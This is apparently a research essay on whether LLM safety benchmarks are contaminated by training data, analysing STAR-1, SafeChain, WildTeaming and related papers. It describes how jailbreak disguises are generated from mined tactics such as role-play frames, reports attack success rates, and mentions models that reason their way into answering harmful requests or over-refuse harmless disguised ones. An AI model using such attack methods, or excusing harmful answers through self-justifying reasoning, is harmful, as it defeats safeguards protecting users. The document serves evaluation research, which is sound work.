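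Sentence embeddings are meant to catch this kind of case. The filter computes the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two prompts. "Landlord" and "owner of my flat" should have similar embeddings even though they share no words. Whether the pair scores above 0.7 depends on the embedding model. Two requests can also have similar embeddings because they share a topic, even if only one is harmful.

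None of the three filters is designed for a request inside a disguise. Suppose someone works the 13 words of the landlord prompt into a story with $n$ different words in all. With equal weights, the similarity between the plain prompt and the story is

$$\frac{13}{\sqrt{13}\,\sqrt{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{13}{n}}$$

This falls to 0.6 at 36 words and to 0.29 at 150 words. The eight-word filter still finds the request if the story quotes it in full, but not if the story rewords it. An embedding of the whole story may mostly reflect the plot.

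This gap affects the WildJailbreak test because WildJailbreak builds its disguised prompts from plain requests. A plain request could survive in STAR-1's training pool while its disguised version appeared in the test, and matching the prompts as written would not reliably connect them. A stricter check would recover the plain request behind each disguised test prompt and compare that with the training set. The filters are much better suited to finding overlap with JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, which Wang and colleagues used in plain form.

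The paper reports only that filtering reduced the total from 529,816 prompts to 40,961. Most of the removed prompts probably repeated others within or across the sources. A separate count, for each source, of training prompts removed for resembling test prompts would show how much contamination the filters found and where it came from.

Papers from 2026 treat overlap between training and test data differently. *ToolSafe* treats any similarity below 0.9 as no leakage. *HARC* reports that its training and test data share topics but no exact prompts, so the test data may still include paraphrases of training prompts. *TAP* concedes that patterns may transfer when training and test data come from the same benchmark. A study of harm monitors keeps near-duplicates on the same side of the split, which directly addresses the problem with random splits described above.

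These rules can lead to very different conclusions about the same data. In Golchin and Wetter's figures, about half of AdvBench's requests have a near-duplicate at a threshold of 0.95, and about nine in ten do at 0.85. How strict a threshold is also depends on the measure, so 0.7 under one embedding model may be stricter or looser than 0.9 under another. Readers can judge a threshold more easily if the paper prints a few pairs from just above and just below it.

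### What happens when models train on HarmBench

Xu and colleagues tried to measure the effect of the overlap that decontamination is meant to prevent. In their main results, newer models such as o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted jailbreaks on HarmBench far better than older ones. One possible explanation was that the newer models' training data included HarmBench, so the researchers ran two experiments to test this.

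For the first, they built a new set of requests with minimal overlap with HarmBench and repeated 13 attacks on nine models. Averaging the results over the attacks gives these success rates:

| Model | HarmBench requests | New requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59.2% | 46.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% | 51.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.9% | 59.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.6% | 60.6% |
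| Qwen2.5-Max | 35.1% | 43.2% |
| o1-mini | 16.8% | 26.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23.2% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 61.8% | 61.0% |

If a model had learned HarmBench's requests, attacks should succeed more often on the new requests than on HarmBench's. That happened with only two of the nine models, Qwen2.5-Max and o1-mini. The o1-mini result is relevant here because OpenAI trained that model with deliberative alignment.

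A few attacks produced most of the rise in both cases. Against Qwen2.5-Max, two attacks that never succeeded on HarmBench succeeded 74% and 66% of the time on the new requests. Without those two, the average success rate falls slightly. Against o1-mini, the success rate of AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack generator, rose from 19.5% to 66%, and that of a persuasion attack rose from 10% to 48%. Without them, the rise in the average shrinks from about nine points to about three. If o1-mini had learned to recognise HarmBench requests, success rates would probably have risen more evenly across attacks. The first experiment therefore gives weak evidence of exposure in two models and none in the other seven.

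In the second experiment, Xu and colleagues deliberately exposed two older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B, to HarmBench by fine-tuning them on it. They then compared them with two newer models, o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Fine-tuning cut the older models' average attack success rate by 27.9 points on HarmBench and 26.1 points on new requests. The newer models' advantage over the older models before fine-tuning was larger, at 40.2 points on HarmBench and 36.0 on new requests. Xu and colleagues conclude that exposure alone cannot explain why newer models are more robust.

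That conclusion is reasonable for these models. The newer models kept a lead over models deliberately trained on HarmBench, by 12.3 points on HarmBench itself and 9.9 points on new requests. But fine-tuning on that single benchmark closed roughly 70% of the gap on both. Such exposure could therefore account for much of an advantage, even if not all of it.

The similarity of the two reductions is better evidence about whether the models memorised requests. If the fine-tuned models had mainly learned to recognise particular requests, the benefit should have largely disappeared on new ones. Instead, about 94% of it carried over. The extra benefit on requests from the training set was 1.8 points, which is too small to distinguish from noise. Baselines for the same model vary by much more than that. PAIR succeeded against the original Mistral model 79.5% of the time in Xu and colleagues' main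 results, but 96% of the time in the fine-tuning experiment. Some results also got worse after fine-tuning. For example, the success rate of a cipher attack against Qwen rose from 14% to 38%.

The newer models' lead on new requests is uncertain for a similar reason. For the same four models, the lead is 31.6 points in the first experiment's per-attack results, not 36.0.

Given the second experiment, a high score on a benchmark whose requests appeared in training need not come from recall, because the same training may help almost as much on requests the model has never seen. The experiment also makes a good result on new requests weaker evidence for the benefit of reasoning. If fine-tuning on one benchmark carries over this well, a paper has to show that reasoning carries over better than other safety training does.

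A model can also do better on new harmful requests by refusing more requests of every kind. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this after STAR-1 training. Two of their models averaged 68.9% on XSTest, a benchmark of borderline questions, when a partial refusal counted as half an answer. Adding 915 harmless training examples raised this average to 78.1% but lowered the average safe rate on harmful prompts from 94.0% to 90.3%. Without a similar test on harmless prompts, a lower attack success rate on new requests does not show that a model recognises harm more accurately.

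Xu and colleagues also wrongly list Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B among the models released before HarmBench. HarmBench appeared in February 2024, Llama 3 8B in April 2024 and Qwen2.5 in September 2024. Of the four models they class as older, only GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral 7B predate the benchmark.

Qwen2.5-7B was released after HarmBench, so it could have trained on the benchmark, though the release date doesn't prove that it did. If it did, its starting score was already lower than it would otherwise have been, and the experiment understates the effect of exposure on a model that had not already trained on the benchmark. The results for Mistral alone would give a cleaner estimate of that effect.

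Exposure to published test prompts can also make a model fail more often, according to a forum report. One possible reason is that pretraining text does not always pair a harmful request with a refusal. Chao and colleagues, for example, maintain a public archive of successful jailbreak prompts and the responses to them, which they hope developers will use to train models to resist attacks. But a model that learned to predict the text of such an archive would be learning to comply. Researchers therefore cannot assume that contamination always makes a safety score look better, because the effect depends on what followed the request in the training text.

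### How much overlap could change a score

When researchers know which test items overlap with the training set, they can work out how much those items could matter. Let $q$ be the overlapping share of the benchmark, $S_o$ the safe rate on the overlapping items and $S_c$ the safe rate on the clean ones. The reported safe rate is

$$S = q\,S_o + (1-q)\,S_c$$

Take a hypothetical model that is safe on 90 of JailbreakBench's 100 requests. Suppose training included all 45 inherited requests and none of the 55 new ones. If the model is safe on 43 of the inherited requests and 47 of the new ones, then $S_o$ is 95.6% and $S_c$ is 85.5%:

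$$0.45 \times 95.6\% + 0.55 \times 85.5\% = 90\%$$

The headline figure is 4.5 points higher than the rate on clean requests. With so few items, however, chance could easily produce that difference. The 95% confidence interval for the overall rate runs from about 83% to 94%. The gap between the two groups is 10.1 points, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.956 \times 0.044}{45} + \frac{0.855 \times 0.145}{55}} \approx 0.057$$

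or 5.7 points. The 95% interval for the gap therefore runs from about −1 to 21 points, so the data fit both no inflation and a great deal of it. Near-duplicates among the items would make the true uncertainty larger still, because they are not independent pieces of evidence.

The two groups may also differ in difficulty. Chao and colleagues found that older datasets covered some categories, such as hacking, much more fully than others, so the inherited and new requests contain different mixtures of harm. If training raises the safe rate above the base model's by more on overlapping items than on clean ones, overlap is a better explanation than difficulty. JailbreakBench labels every request with its source, so a researcher who kept the result for each request could make this comparison without a new experiment.

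Even without individual results, the total puts a limit on the effect. In the worst case for a paper's claim, every overlapping item is safe and all the failures fall on clean items. The clean rate then cannot be lower than

$$S_c \ge \frac{S - q}{1 - q}$$

After STAR-1 training, Wang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model was safe on 99 of JailbreakBench's 100 requests. Even if it had memorised all 45 inherited requests, it was safe on at least 54 of the 55 new ones (98%). The smallest model was safe on 96 requests, including at least 51 of the new ones (93%). Before training, it was safe on only 19 requests, so it was safe on at most 35% of the new ones. Its safe rate on the new requests therefore rose by at least 58 percentage points. The three largest models scored 100% on StrongREJECT, so they were safe on all of its clean items.

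Requests inherited from AdvBench and HarmBench therefore cannot explain most of STAR-1's improvement on plain requests. This conclusion assumes that the 55 new requests were absent from training, but a close paraphrase could have entered through one of the other sources. It also does not cover the 250 WildJailbreak prompts, since nobody has published how many of their underlying requests also appeared in the training set.

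## Jailbreak templates and attack generators shared by training and test

A test can consist entirely of new requests and still reuse the jailbreak techniques from training. Filters for similar prompts mostly miss this, because the same technique can be worded in different ways. The table compares three other prompts with the following harmless one, again counting every word equally: "You are a retired lighthouse keeper. Stay in character and tell your niece how to bake bread."

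| Second prompt | What the two prompts share | Longest shared run | Word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are a retired lighthouse keeper. Stay in character and tell your niece why leaves fall." | The frame, word for word | 13 words | 0.79 |
| "Imagine being an old ship's cook. Never drop the role while explaining knots for a young sailor." | The kind of frame | 1 word | 0.06 |
| "How do I bake bread?" | The request | 2 words | 0.33 |

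STAR-1's word filters, with their limits of eight shared words and a similarity of 0.6, would catch only the first pair. The ship's cook prompt would pass, although it also tells the model to take a role and stay in it. Such filters work against collections that paste requests into a fixed script, but do little against a generator that writes each disguise from scratch. Sentence embeddings may help somewhat, but they also respond to details such as the lighthouse and the bread.

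### How WildTeaming writes its disguises

WildJailbreak, the largest source of STAR-1's training pool and the only source of SafeChain's prompts, comes from WildTeaming, a generator that writes a new disguise each time. *WildTeaming at Scale*, the paper that describes the generator, started with single-turn exchanges that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged in two public collections of real conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. It gave the prompts from these exchanges to a lightly safety-trained model and kept the roughly 16,850 that drew an answer Llama Guard judged harmful.

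The researchers then read about 200 of the prompts and defined 35 tactics, their word for the separate tricks that make up a disguise. They used GPT-4 to extend the list. For each prompt, GPT-4 extracted the plain request and named the tactics it found, with a definition and an excerpt for each. This produced 105,438 tactics, about six per prompt. Many were the same trick under different names, so the researchers grouped them into 5,688 clusters by the similarity of their definitions.

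The program makes a new jailbreak by picking tactics at random and having a language model use them to rewrite a plain request. To build the dataset, it picked two to seven tactics per rewrite and used GPT-4 and Mixtral, an open model, to do the rewriting. Two classifiers then checked the rewrites of harmful requests and removed any that had drifted off topic or no longer posed a risk. The dataset pairs each remaining rewrite with the refusal that GPT-3.5 had written for the plain request.

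The dataset also has harmless look-alikes. GPT-4 wrote plain questions that only sound dangerous, WildTeaming disguised them in the same way, and GPT-3.5 answered them helpfully. The training part has four kinds of prompt:

| | Plain | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 50,050 | 82,728 |
| **Harmless** | 50,050 | 78,706 |

Researchers still work with the collection, for example in *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026).

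### New prompts from a familiar generator

In the notation used earlier, WildTeaming makes a jailbreak prompt $x$ in two draws:

$$\{t_1,\dots,t_n\} \sim \mathbb{T}, \qquad x \sim M_{\text{attack}}(\,\cdot \mid P_{\text{harm}};\ t_1,\dots,t_n)$$

Here $\mathbb{T}$ is the pool of tactics and $M_{\text{attack}}$ is the model that writes the disguise. If training and test prompts both come from this procedure, they draw on the same pool and are written by the same models, GPT-4 and Mixtral, so they also share those models' stylistic patterns. A test prompt will usually contain a new combination of tactics, since 5,688 clusters allow 16 million pairs alone, but the individual tactics may have appeared in training.

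WildTeaming also combines requests and tactics at random and makes no use of earlier successes, as *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) points out. Its attacks therefore don't adapt to the model under test, even when the developer has trained that model on WildTeaming's output.

How familiar the tactics are depends on how many disguised prompts the training set contains. Suppose the program draws evenly from $C$ clusters and uses $k$ tactics per prompt on average. After $m$ disguised training prompts, the expected share of clusters that the model has met at least once is about

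$$1 - e^{-mk/C}$$

With $C = 5{,}688$ and $k = 4.5$, the middle of the range from two to seven, SafeChain's 9,297 disguised harmful prompts would cover 99.9% of the clusters. Even if all 1,000 of STAR-1's examples were disguised WildJailbreak prompts, they would cover about 55%, and 100 such prompts would cover about 8%. If the program favours common tactics, these figures understate how likely a typical test tactic is to be familiar.

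A shared generator is a much bigger concern for SafeChain than for STAR-1, whose final training set may contain few of the generator's prompts. The WildJailbreak paper describes its evaluation prompts, 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless, as "held-out in-domain", but Wang and colleagues labeled a test from the same dataset out-of-distribution.

### What a shared disguise does to the score

*WildTeaming at Scale* also tests familiar and unfamiliar disguises separately. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on general instructions with the refusals removed, then repeated the training with different safety data added. None of the added answers contained safety reasoning. The first three result columns give attack success rates in per cent, and the last gives the percentage of harmless disguised prompts that the model refused.

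| Safety data added | HarmBench, plain | "Do Anything Now" | WildJailbreak, harmful | WildJailbreak, harmless: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 66.0 | 71.0 | 0.8 |
| Older public datasets | 66.0 | 27.3 | 67.7 | 0.4 |
| WildJailbreak, plain only | 1.9 | 43.7 | 57.5 | 1.2 |
| WildJailbreak, disguised harmful only | 32.1 | 44.3 | 1.0 | 54.8 |
| WildJailbreak, all disguised | 20.8 | 16.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
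| WildJailbreak, all four kinds | 3.1 | 14.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

Training only on disguised harmful prompts cut the attack success rate on WildJailbreak's own test from 71.0% to 1.0%. On the "Do Anything Now" prompts, which other people wrote, the rate after the same training was 44.3%. The model also refused more than half of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak disguises. It had evidently learned to treat the disguise as a reason to refuse, but anyone who looked only at the 1.0% would have concluded that it recognised harm.

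The older public datasets included the "Do Anything Now" collection, which also supplied the test in the second results column. The model trained on these datasets gave in to 27.3% of the jailbreaks in that test but to 66.0% of HarmBench's plain requests. Jailbreak templates normally make a harmful request more likely to succeed. The two tests use different requests, but the most obvious explanation for the reversal is that the model was familiar with the templates from training.

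Adding the harmless look-alikes cut refusals of harmless disguised prompts from 54.8% to 2.8%, while attacks from WildJailbreak still succeeded only 2.5% of the time. It also cut the success rate of the "Do Anything Now" attacks from 44.3% to 16.0%, even though the added examples contained nothing to refuse. Once a disguise no longer indicated whether to refuse, the model probably had to rely on the request inside it, and this carried over to disguises from another source. The larger amount of training data may also explain part of the gain.

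Even the 16.0% was not measured on wholly unfamiliar tactics. WildTeaming found its tactics in real conversations, and chat users paste "Do Anything Now" prompts into those. The researchers counted 510 tactic clusters in the "Do Anything Now" collection, but they counted each source separately, so we can't tell how many of the 510 are also among the 5,688.

### Which WildJailbreak prompts STAR-1 and SafeChain used

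STAR-1 and SafeChain both take training requests from WildJailbreak and test on 250 of its jailbreak prompts. STAR-1 lists 261,000 WildJailbreak prompts among its sources. The dataset's training part has 261,534 prompts, and Ai2, the research institute that released it, describes the 262,000 items as training examples. STAR-1's pool therefore probably contained the whole training part and none of the evaluation prompts. SafeChain drew 12,500 prompts of each of WildJailbreak's four kinds, which also points to the training part, because the evaluation part has no plain prompts and far too few disguised ones.

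Neither Wang and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues say which part of WildJailbreak supplied their 250 randomly chosen test prompts. Jiang and colleagues' collection on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists a separate set of 300 rows named WildJailbreakEval. That size would fit the 250 prompts plus the 50 that SafeChain uses as a smaller test, but the listing doesn't give their origin. Matching those rows against the two parts of WildJailbreak would settle the question for SafeChain.

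STAR-1's training set should contain no exact copies of the test prompts, whichever part they came from. Prompts from the evaluation part were not in the training pool, and decontamination should have removed exact copies of prompts from the training part, since at least one of the three filters catches an identical prompt of any length. In either case, reworded versions of the same request or the same disguise could remain.

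SafeChain has more at stake, because Jiang and colleagues describe no comparison of training prompts with test prompts. If they drew the 250 at random from the 82,728 disguised harmful prompts in the training part, the expected number that also ended up in the final training set is

$$250 \times \frac{9{,}297}{82{,}728} \approx 28$$

The 7-billion-parameter model already gave safe responses on about half of the test before training. Exact copies could therefore have turned about 14 unsafe responses into safe ones, which would account for 5.7 of the 11.6 percentage points gained. If the test came from the evaluation part, the expected number of exact copies is close to zero.

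However, training on prompts from the same generator as the test prompts did not guarantee a high score. The model trained on SafeChain, which pairs its prompts with reasoning and answers from the 70-billion-parameter version of R1, had a safe rate of 61.2% on the 250 test prompts. When Jiang and colleagues trained the same model on the same prompts with GPT-3.5's answers instead, the safe rate was 96.8%. The score therefore also depended heavily on the responses paired with the training prompts.

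### Training on plain requests and testing on disguised ones

Yong and Bach come closer to testing with unfamiliar disguises. Their *Self-Jailbreaking* studies models that become unsafe after further training on mathematics or code and then justify answering harmful requests in their reasoning, for instance by assuming that the user is a security tester. As a remedy, they mixed 50 examples from STAR-1 (5% of the set) into the 1,000 science and mathematics examples that had produced one such model, s1.1-7B. They did the same with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

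The evaluation used three known attacks on StrongREJECT's requests, as well as prompts from WildJailbreak. GPT-5 rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and any score above 1 counted as a successful attack. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, without and with the 50 safety examples.

| Test | s1.1-7B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, plain | 80.2 → 4.9 | 81.7 → 8.1 |
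| With a published "adaptive" attack | 85.4 → 14.3 | 87.2 → 16.7 |
| With past-tense rewriting | 88.6 → 16.8 | 89.4 → 17.2 |
| With prefilling, which starts the model's answer for it | 92.1 → 14.6 | 93.8 → 14.4 |
| WildJailbreak | 90.7 → 19.7 | 94.1 → 24.6 |

Training on 50 examples stopped most of the successful attacks in every row. Both models did worst on WildJailbreak, and more data of the same kind barely helped. With the full STAR-1 set, WildJailbreak attacks still succeeded 21.4% of the time, only 3.2 points less than against the Llama model trained on 50 examples. Yong and Bach infer that safety reasoning training "needs to incorporate adversarial elements" rather than rely only on plain harmful prompts.

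The gap behind this conclusion is small for one of the two models. WildJailbreak succeeded 2.9 points more often than past-tense rewriting against s1.1-7B and 7.4 points more often against the Llama model. Some of the difference may also come from the requests, because WildJailbreak uses its own while the three attacks above it all use StrongREJECT's. Applying WildTeaming's tactics to StrongREJECT's requests would isolate the effect of the disguise.

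Some of the training examples may also have been disguised, although Yong and Bach describe them as plain. STAR-1's pool included disguised prompts from WildJailbreak, prompts that the ALERT dataset had built from templates, and prompts that the UltraSafety dataset had expanded with AutoDAN, an attack generator. Wang and colleagues describe no step specifically for removing disguised prompts. The final 1,000 examples are public, so a reader could check them by hand in a day or two.

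The other methods in Yong and Bach's comparison complicate the conclusion further. SafeChain included thousands of disguised prompts from WildJailbreak, yet attacks from that dataset succeeded 47.0% of the time against the SafeChain model, more than twice the rate for STAR-1. RECAP, which trains models to recover from flawed reasoning, had the lowest rate, 11.3%. Because these methods differ in much more than their prompts, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of adversarial examples. The WildTeaming experiment is better evidence for the recommendation. Adding disguised prompts to plain ones in that experiment cut the attack success rate from 57.5% to 1.7% on WildJailbreak and from 43.7% to 14.0% on "Do Anything Now".

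Plain examples without reasoning lowered WildJailbreak's success rate by 13.5 points in the WildTeaming experiment, while 50 plain examples with reasoning lowered it by 71 points for s1.1-7B. The reasoning may not explain why the second set protected better against disguised requests, because the models also had different histories. The WildTeaming researchers started from a Llama 2 model without safety training. Yong and Bach started from Qwen's instruction-following model, which complied with fewer than 5% of StrongREJECT's requests before its training on mathematics. Their 50 examples may have restored an ability the model had before that training.

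### Whether new attacks recombine old tactics

WildTeaming's random draws are an extreme case of a wider pattern. If most new jailbreaks reuse tactics from earlier ones, an attack published years after a defence can still contain little that is new to it. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025) takes this reuse of tactics as its central hypothesis. Its researchers extracted the separate skills from 32 attack papers published over two years and compressed them into a small dictionary of basic skills. A few skills from earlier attacks accounted well for later ones, and the fit improved as the dictionary covered more skills. Models trained on varied combinations of skills also resisted unseen attacks better than models trained on individual attacks.

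The split by date is a strength because later attacks cannot have shaped a dictionary built from earlier ones. The improvement with coverage is weaker evidence than it seems, since a larger dictionary can describe more of almost anything. A convincing comparison would also measure how well the same dictionary describes ordinary prompts.

Recombination has also worked for people who build attacks. *STAR* (Liu et al., 2026), which is unrelated to the STAR-1 dataset, extracts the main components of existing strategies and recombines them into new ones. Its generator beat earlier ones in both success rate and variety. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (2025) used GPT-4o to extract the key ideas from a large collection of jailbreak papers, then used those ideas to prepare an attacking model. After one round of training, that model's single-turn attacks succeeded 73% of the time against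 one hardened model and 57% of the time against another. Old ideas are therefore enough to make effective new attacks, though these results don't establish that every new attack is made from them.

The counts in *WildTeaming at Scale* support both sides. The average cluster contains 18 or 19 separate sightings of a tactic, so repetition is common. But the researchers found 2,526 clusters in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 3,903 in WildChat, and 5,688 in the two together. If the clustering was consistent, only about 740 appear in both:

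$$2{,}526 + 3{,}903 - 5{,}688 = 741$$

By that measure, about 80% of the tactics in WildChat would be new to a model trained on every tactic in LMSYS-Chat-1M, even though both are collections of ordinary chats. Many of these clusters may be rare, and some may exist only because GPT-4 defined the same tactic in two ways. WildTeaming's successful attacks on HarmBench used only 39 to 61 clusters, depending on the target model, which also suggests that a small set of tactics is common. How much of a new attack counts as old therefore depends on how finely the tactics are divided and whether common ones count for more than rare ones.

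*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) starts from the opposite premise, that real jailbreaks keep evolving and often fall outside a defence's training data. It therefore proposes a defence that uses no knowledge of jailbreak strategies. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a model can handle each tactic in a prompt on its own and still fail when they are combined.

An "unseen template" can therefore be new in its wording, in its combination of tactics or in the tactics themselves. WildJailbreak's test prompts are new in wording and usually in combination, but rarely in tactics for a model trained on a large sample of the same dataset. Success on them is evidence that the model can handle rewordings and new combinations of familiar tactics. That is useful if most future attacks are of this kind, but it doesn't show how the model would respond to a new tactic.

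### Labelling templates instead of prompts

An audit of disguises needs to compare lists of tactics, because comparing prompts misses cases like the lighthouse keeper and the ship's cook. The audit can use the procedure that WildTeaming carried out with GPT-4. For each training and test prompt, a labelling model extracts the plain request and lists the tactics with their definitions. The auditor then groups tactics with similar definitions across both sets. The auditor can also use the extracted requests to check the hidden requests, which STAR-1's filters could not do.

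If $T(x)$ is the set of tactics in a test prompt $x$ and $T_{\text{train}}$ is the set of all tactics in training, a simple measure of how new the disguise is would be

$$\nu(x) = \frac{|\,T(x) \setminus T_{\text{train}}\,|}{|\,T(x)\,|}$$

$\nu$ is the share of a test prompt's tactics that never occurred in training. If the lighthouse keeper prompt is in the training set and the ship's cook prompt is in the test set, both get the labels "take a role" and "stay in it", so the cook prompt scores zero even though the two share only the word "a". A paper could report the attack success rate separately for prompts with low and high $\nu$. A model that recognises disguises should do clearly worse when $\nu$ is high, while a model that judges requests should do about equally well on both groups, provided the requests are equally difficult. A prompt that scores zero may still combine known tactics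 in a new way, which the auditor can record separately.

For STAR-1 this would mean labelling 1,000 training examples and 250 test prompts, a small job for a model with a person checking a sample. Test prompts would look newer than they are if the model missed tactics in the training set, and older if it forced every trick into an existing category. The result would also depend on how broad the categories are. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* credits WildJailbreak with over 13,000 tactics, while the dataset's creators count 5,688 clusters.

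Researchers who build a new test can hold out tactics from the start, but splitting an existing dataset works poorly. If every prompt contains four tactics and researchers reserve a fifth of the tactic clusters for testing, only 41% of the prompts contain no reserved tactics and can stay in training. Just 0.16% contain only reserved tactics, or about 130 of WildJailbreak's 82,728 disguised harmful prompts. It would be easier to generate new test prompts from the reserved tactics alone, using a writing model that supplied no training data, and to disguise an equal number of harmless requests in the same way. The harmless requests would show whether a model refuses everything in an elaborate disguise.

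## Harm categories and policy texts shared by training and test

A test may use new requests and new disguises but still cover the same kinds of harm as the training set and follow the same rules about what counts as harmful. The kinds of harm usually come from a harm taxonomy, a list of categories that researchers use to collect, sort or balance prompts.

STAR-1's taxonomy affected almost every stage of its construction. Wang and colleagues set aside requests that fitted none of the eight categories, including borderline ones such as political topics that countries handle differently. They told the teacher model to cite the relevant parts of each category's policy, and GPT-4o gave full marks only to reasoning that used the content of the relevant rules and mentioned no others. The final training set therefore consists of reasoning tied to a policy. In one example, a user wants to find and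 threaten witnesses, and the reasoning cites the first section of the harassment policy as grounds for refusing.

A test benchmark's taxonomy determines how much each kind of harm counts toward the score. JailbreakBench has ten requests in each of its ten categories, and StrongREJECT has at least 50 in each of its six. The same model could score differently under a different list of categories.

### Four taxonomies compared

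The table matches the categories by their names and published descriptions. The matches are approximate.

| STAR-1 (8 categories) | JailbreakBench (10) | HarmBench (7) | StrongREJECT (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment, hate, discrimination | Harassment, discrimination | Harassment and bullying | Hate, harassment, discrimination |
| Sexual and adult content | Sexual and adult content | Parts of "general harm" and "illegal activities" | Sexual content |
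| Violence and physical harm | Physical harm | Chemical and biological weapons and drugs; part of "illegal activities" | Violence |
| Self-harm | No separate category | Parts of "harassment" and "illegal activities" | No separate category |
| Illicit and criminal behaviour | Malware and hacking; fraud and deception | Cybercrime; illegal activities | Illegal goods and services; non-violent crimes |
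| Misinformation, disinformation | Disinformation | Misinformation, disinformation | Disinformation and deception |
| Privacy and personal data | Privacy | Part of "general harm" | No separate category |
| Intellectual property | No separate category | Copyright violations | No separate category |
| No counterpart | Economic harm; expert advice; government decision-making | Rest of "general harm" | None |
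| **Company policies used:** OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection AI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepInfra |

Every StrongREJECT category has a counterpart in STAR-1, so the benchmark contains no new kind of harm for a model trained on STAR-1. Souly and colleagues chose only categories that all five companies prohibit and that leading models already refused. Wang and colleagues also dropped borderline requests, so contested cases are scarce in both the training set and this test.

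JailbreakBench has three categories without a clear counterpart, which together contain 30 requests. In STAR-1's results, the smallest trained model was safe on 96 of the benchmark's 100 requests, so it was safe on at least 26 of these 30. Before training it was safe on only 19 of the 100, so training made it safe on at least seven more of the 30. The larger models were safe on at least 28 of the 30 after training, but they may already have been safe on all 30 before it.

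This suggests some transfer beyond the named categories, but the evidence is weak. A request filed under government decision-making may still involve a crime that STAR-1 covers. The judge, Llama Guard, also has its own taxonomy, and the list that Chao and colleagues printed for its first two versions omits expert advice and government decisions. Later versions have longer lists, but a response may still pass because it fits none of the judge's categories.

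Labels also differ between papers. Chao and colleagues file a phishing email under privacy, while Mazeika and colleagues place fraud and scams under illegal activities. Wang and colleagues let a request belong to several categories. *TukaBench* (2026), a jailbreak benchmark for African languages, uses JailbreakBench's ten categories and assigns each prompt only to its dominant harm. A training set can therefore lack a category's label but still contain requests of that kind under another label.

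A new benchmark may reuse an existing harm taxonomy. BELLS, a benchmark described in *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), uses JailbreakBench's ten categories and adds an eleventh for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. *Think Before Refusal* (2025), which trains models to reflect before refusing, also based the seven categories in its training set on existing risk taxonomies.

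### Company policies on both sides

The categories look alike partly because researchers used the same documents. Wang and colleagues wrote STAR-1's policies from the usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Chao and colleagues consulted OpenAI's usage policies when choosing JailbreakBench's requests and categories. JailbreakBench therefore partly measures whether a model trained on STAR-1 applies a document it was taught.

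Policy text also influenced the requests in STAR-1. One of the dataset's 18 sources is HEx-PHI, a benchmark from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). The paper took 11 categories directly from the prohibited uses listed by OpenAI and Meta and collected 30 harmful instructions for each.

However, the overlap is looser than if both used the same text. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model, whereas STAR-1's policies describe how the model should respond. The harassment policy, for example, calls for refusing hateful requests but allows academic discussion of hate speech and suggests asking a clarifying question when the purpose is unclear. A benchmark of plainly harmful requests tests only the refusal rule. OpenAI also revises its policies, so the version Wang and colleagues consulted in March 2025 may differ from the one used for JailbreakBench.

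Wang and colleagues credit the policies with part of STAR-1's success. They compared it with a random 1,000 examples from SafeChain, whose reasoning does not cite policies. Averaged over the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models, STAR-1's safe rate was higher by these margins:

| Test | STAR-1's lead over SafeChain (points) |
|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 46.5 |
| StrongREJECT | 29.7 |
| WildJailbreak | 17.0 |
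| WildChat | 7.6 |

The lead was largest on the two benchmarks with categories based on company policies, which would be expected if learning the policies helped most on tests derived from them. But the training sets also differ in their requests, teacher models and filters. SafeChain took its prompts from WildJailbreak, which may have helped it on that test, and its models already had a safe rate of about 80% on WildChat, which left less room for a lead. Training on the same requests with and without the policy text would isolate the effect of the policies.

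Using the same policy in training and test is reasonable when the claim is about compliance. A developer that wants its model to follow a set of rules should test the model on those rules. If the model applies a familiar rule to a new request that is disguised in a new way, it has done what the developer wanted.

The overlap weakens the claim that safety reasoning gives a model a general understanding of harm. That claim implies that the model can recognise harms its rules do not mention, but a test built from the same rules contains few such harms. Requests based on consumer-protection law, for example, might be a better test, provided the training policies do not already cover them.

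Shared policy text also complicates comparisons with answer-only training. In STAR-1, the policy content appears mainly in the reasoning, so removing the reasoning also removes most of the policy. A model trained only on the answers may then do worse because it doesn't work through the request, or because it never learned the rules. An answer-only control also trained on the policies as ordinary text would help distinguish these explanations.

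### Experiments that withhold a category

Researchers can test whether a model has learned a broader idea of harm by leaving one harm category out of the safety training and testing on it. No published experiment appears to have done this with matched reasoning-based and answer-only training. The closest work studies other kinds of safety training.

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, started with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that they had trained to be helpful but not to refuse. They wrote four constitutions, or lists of principles. Three were based on consequentialism, Kantian ethics and virtue ethics, and the fourth made the model subordinate to humans. A larger model used each constitution to criticise and revise answers to harmful prompts, and the researchers then trained the Mistral model on the revised answers.

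Every training set had 1,000 examples, half of them about general helpfulness. The other half covered many kinds of harm for the "broad" models, and only harassment or only illegal acts for the "narrow" models. The researchers removed any harassment example that also concerned weapons and any illegal-acts example that also concerned misinformation. They tested all the models on HarmBench.

Under all four constitutions, narrow training made the model significantly safer than the helpful-only model, on the full benchmark and on the categories removed from training. The constitution that worked best in broad training did not always generalize best from narrow training, so a developer can't assume that the safest model on familiar categories will also be the safest on new ones.

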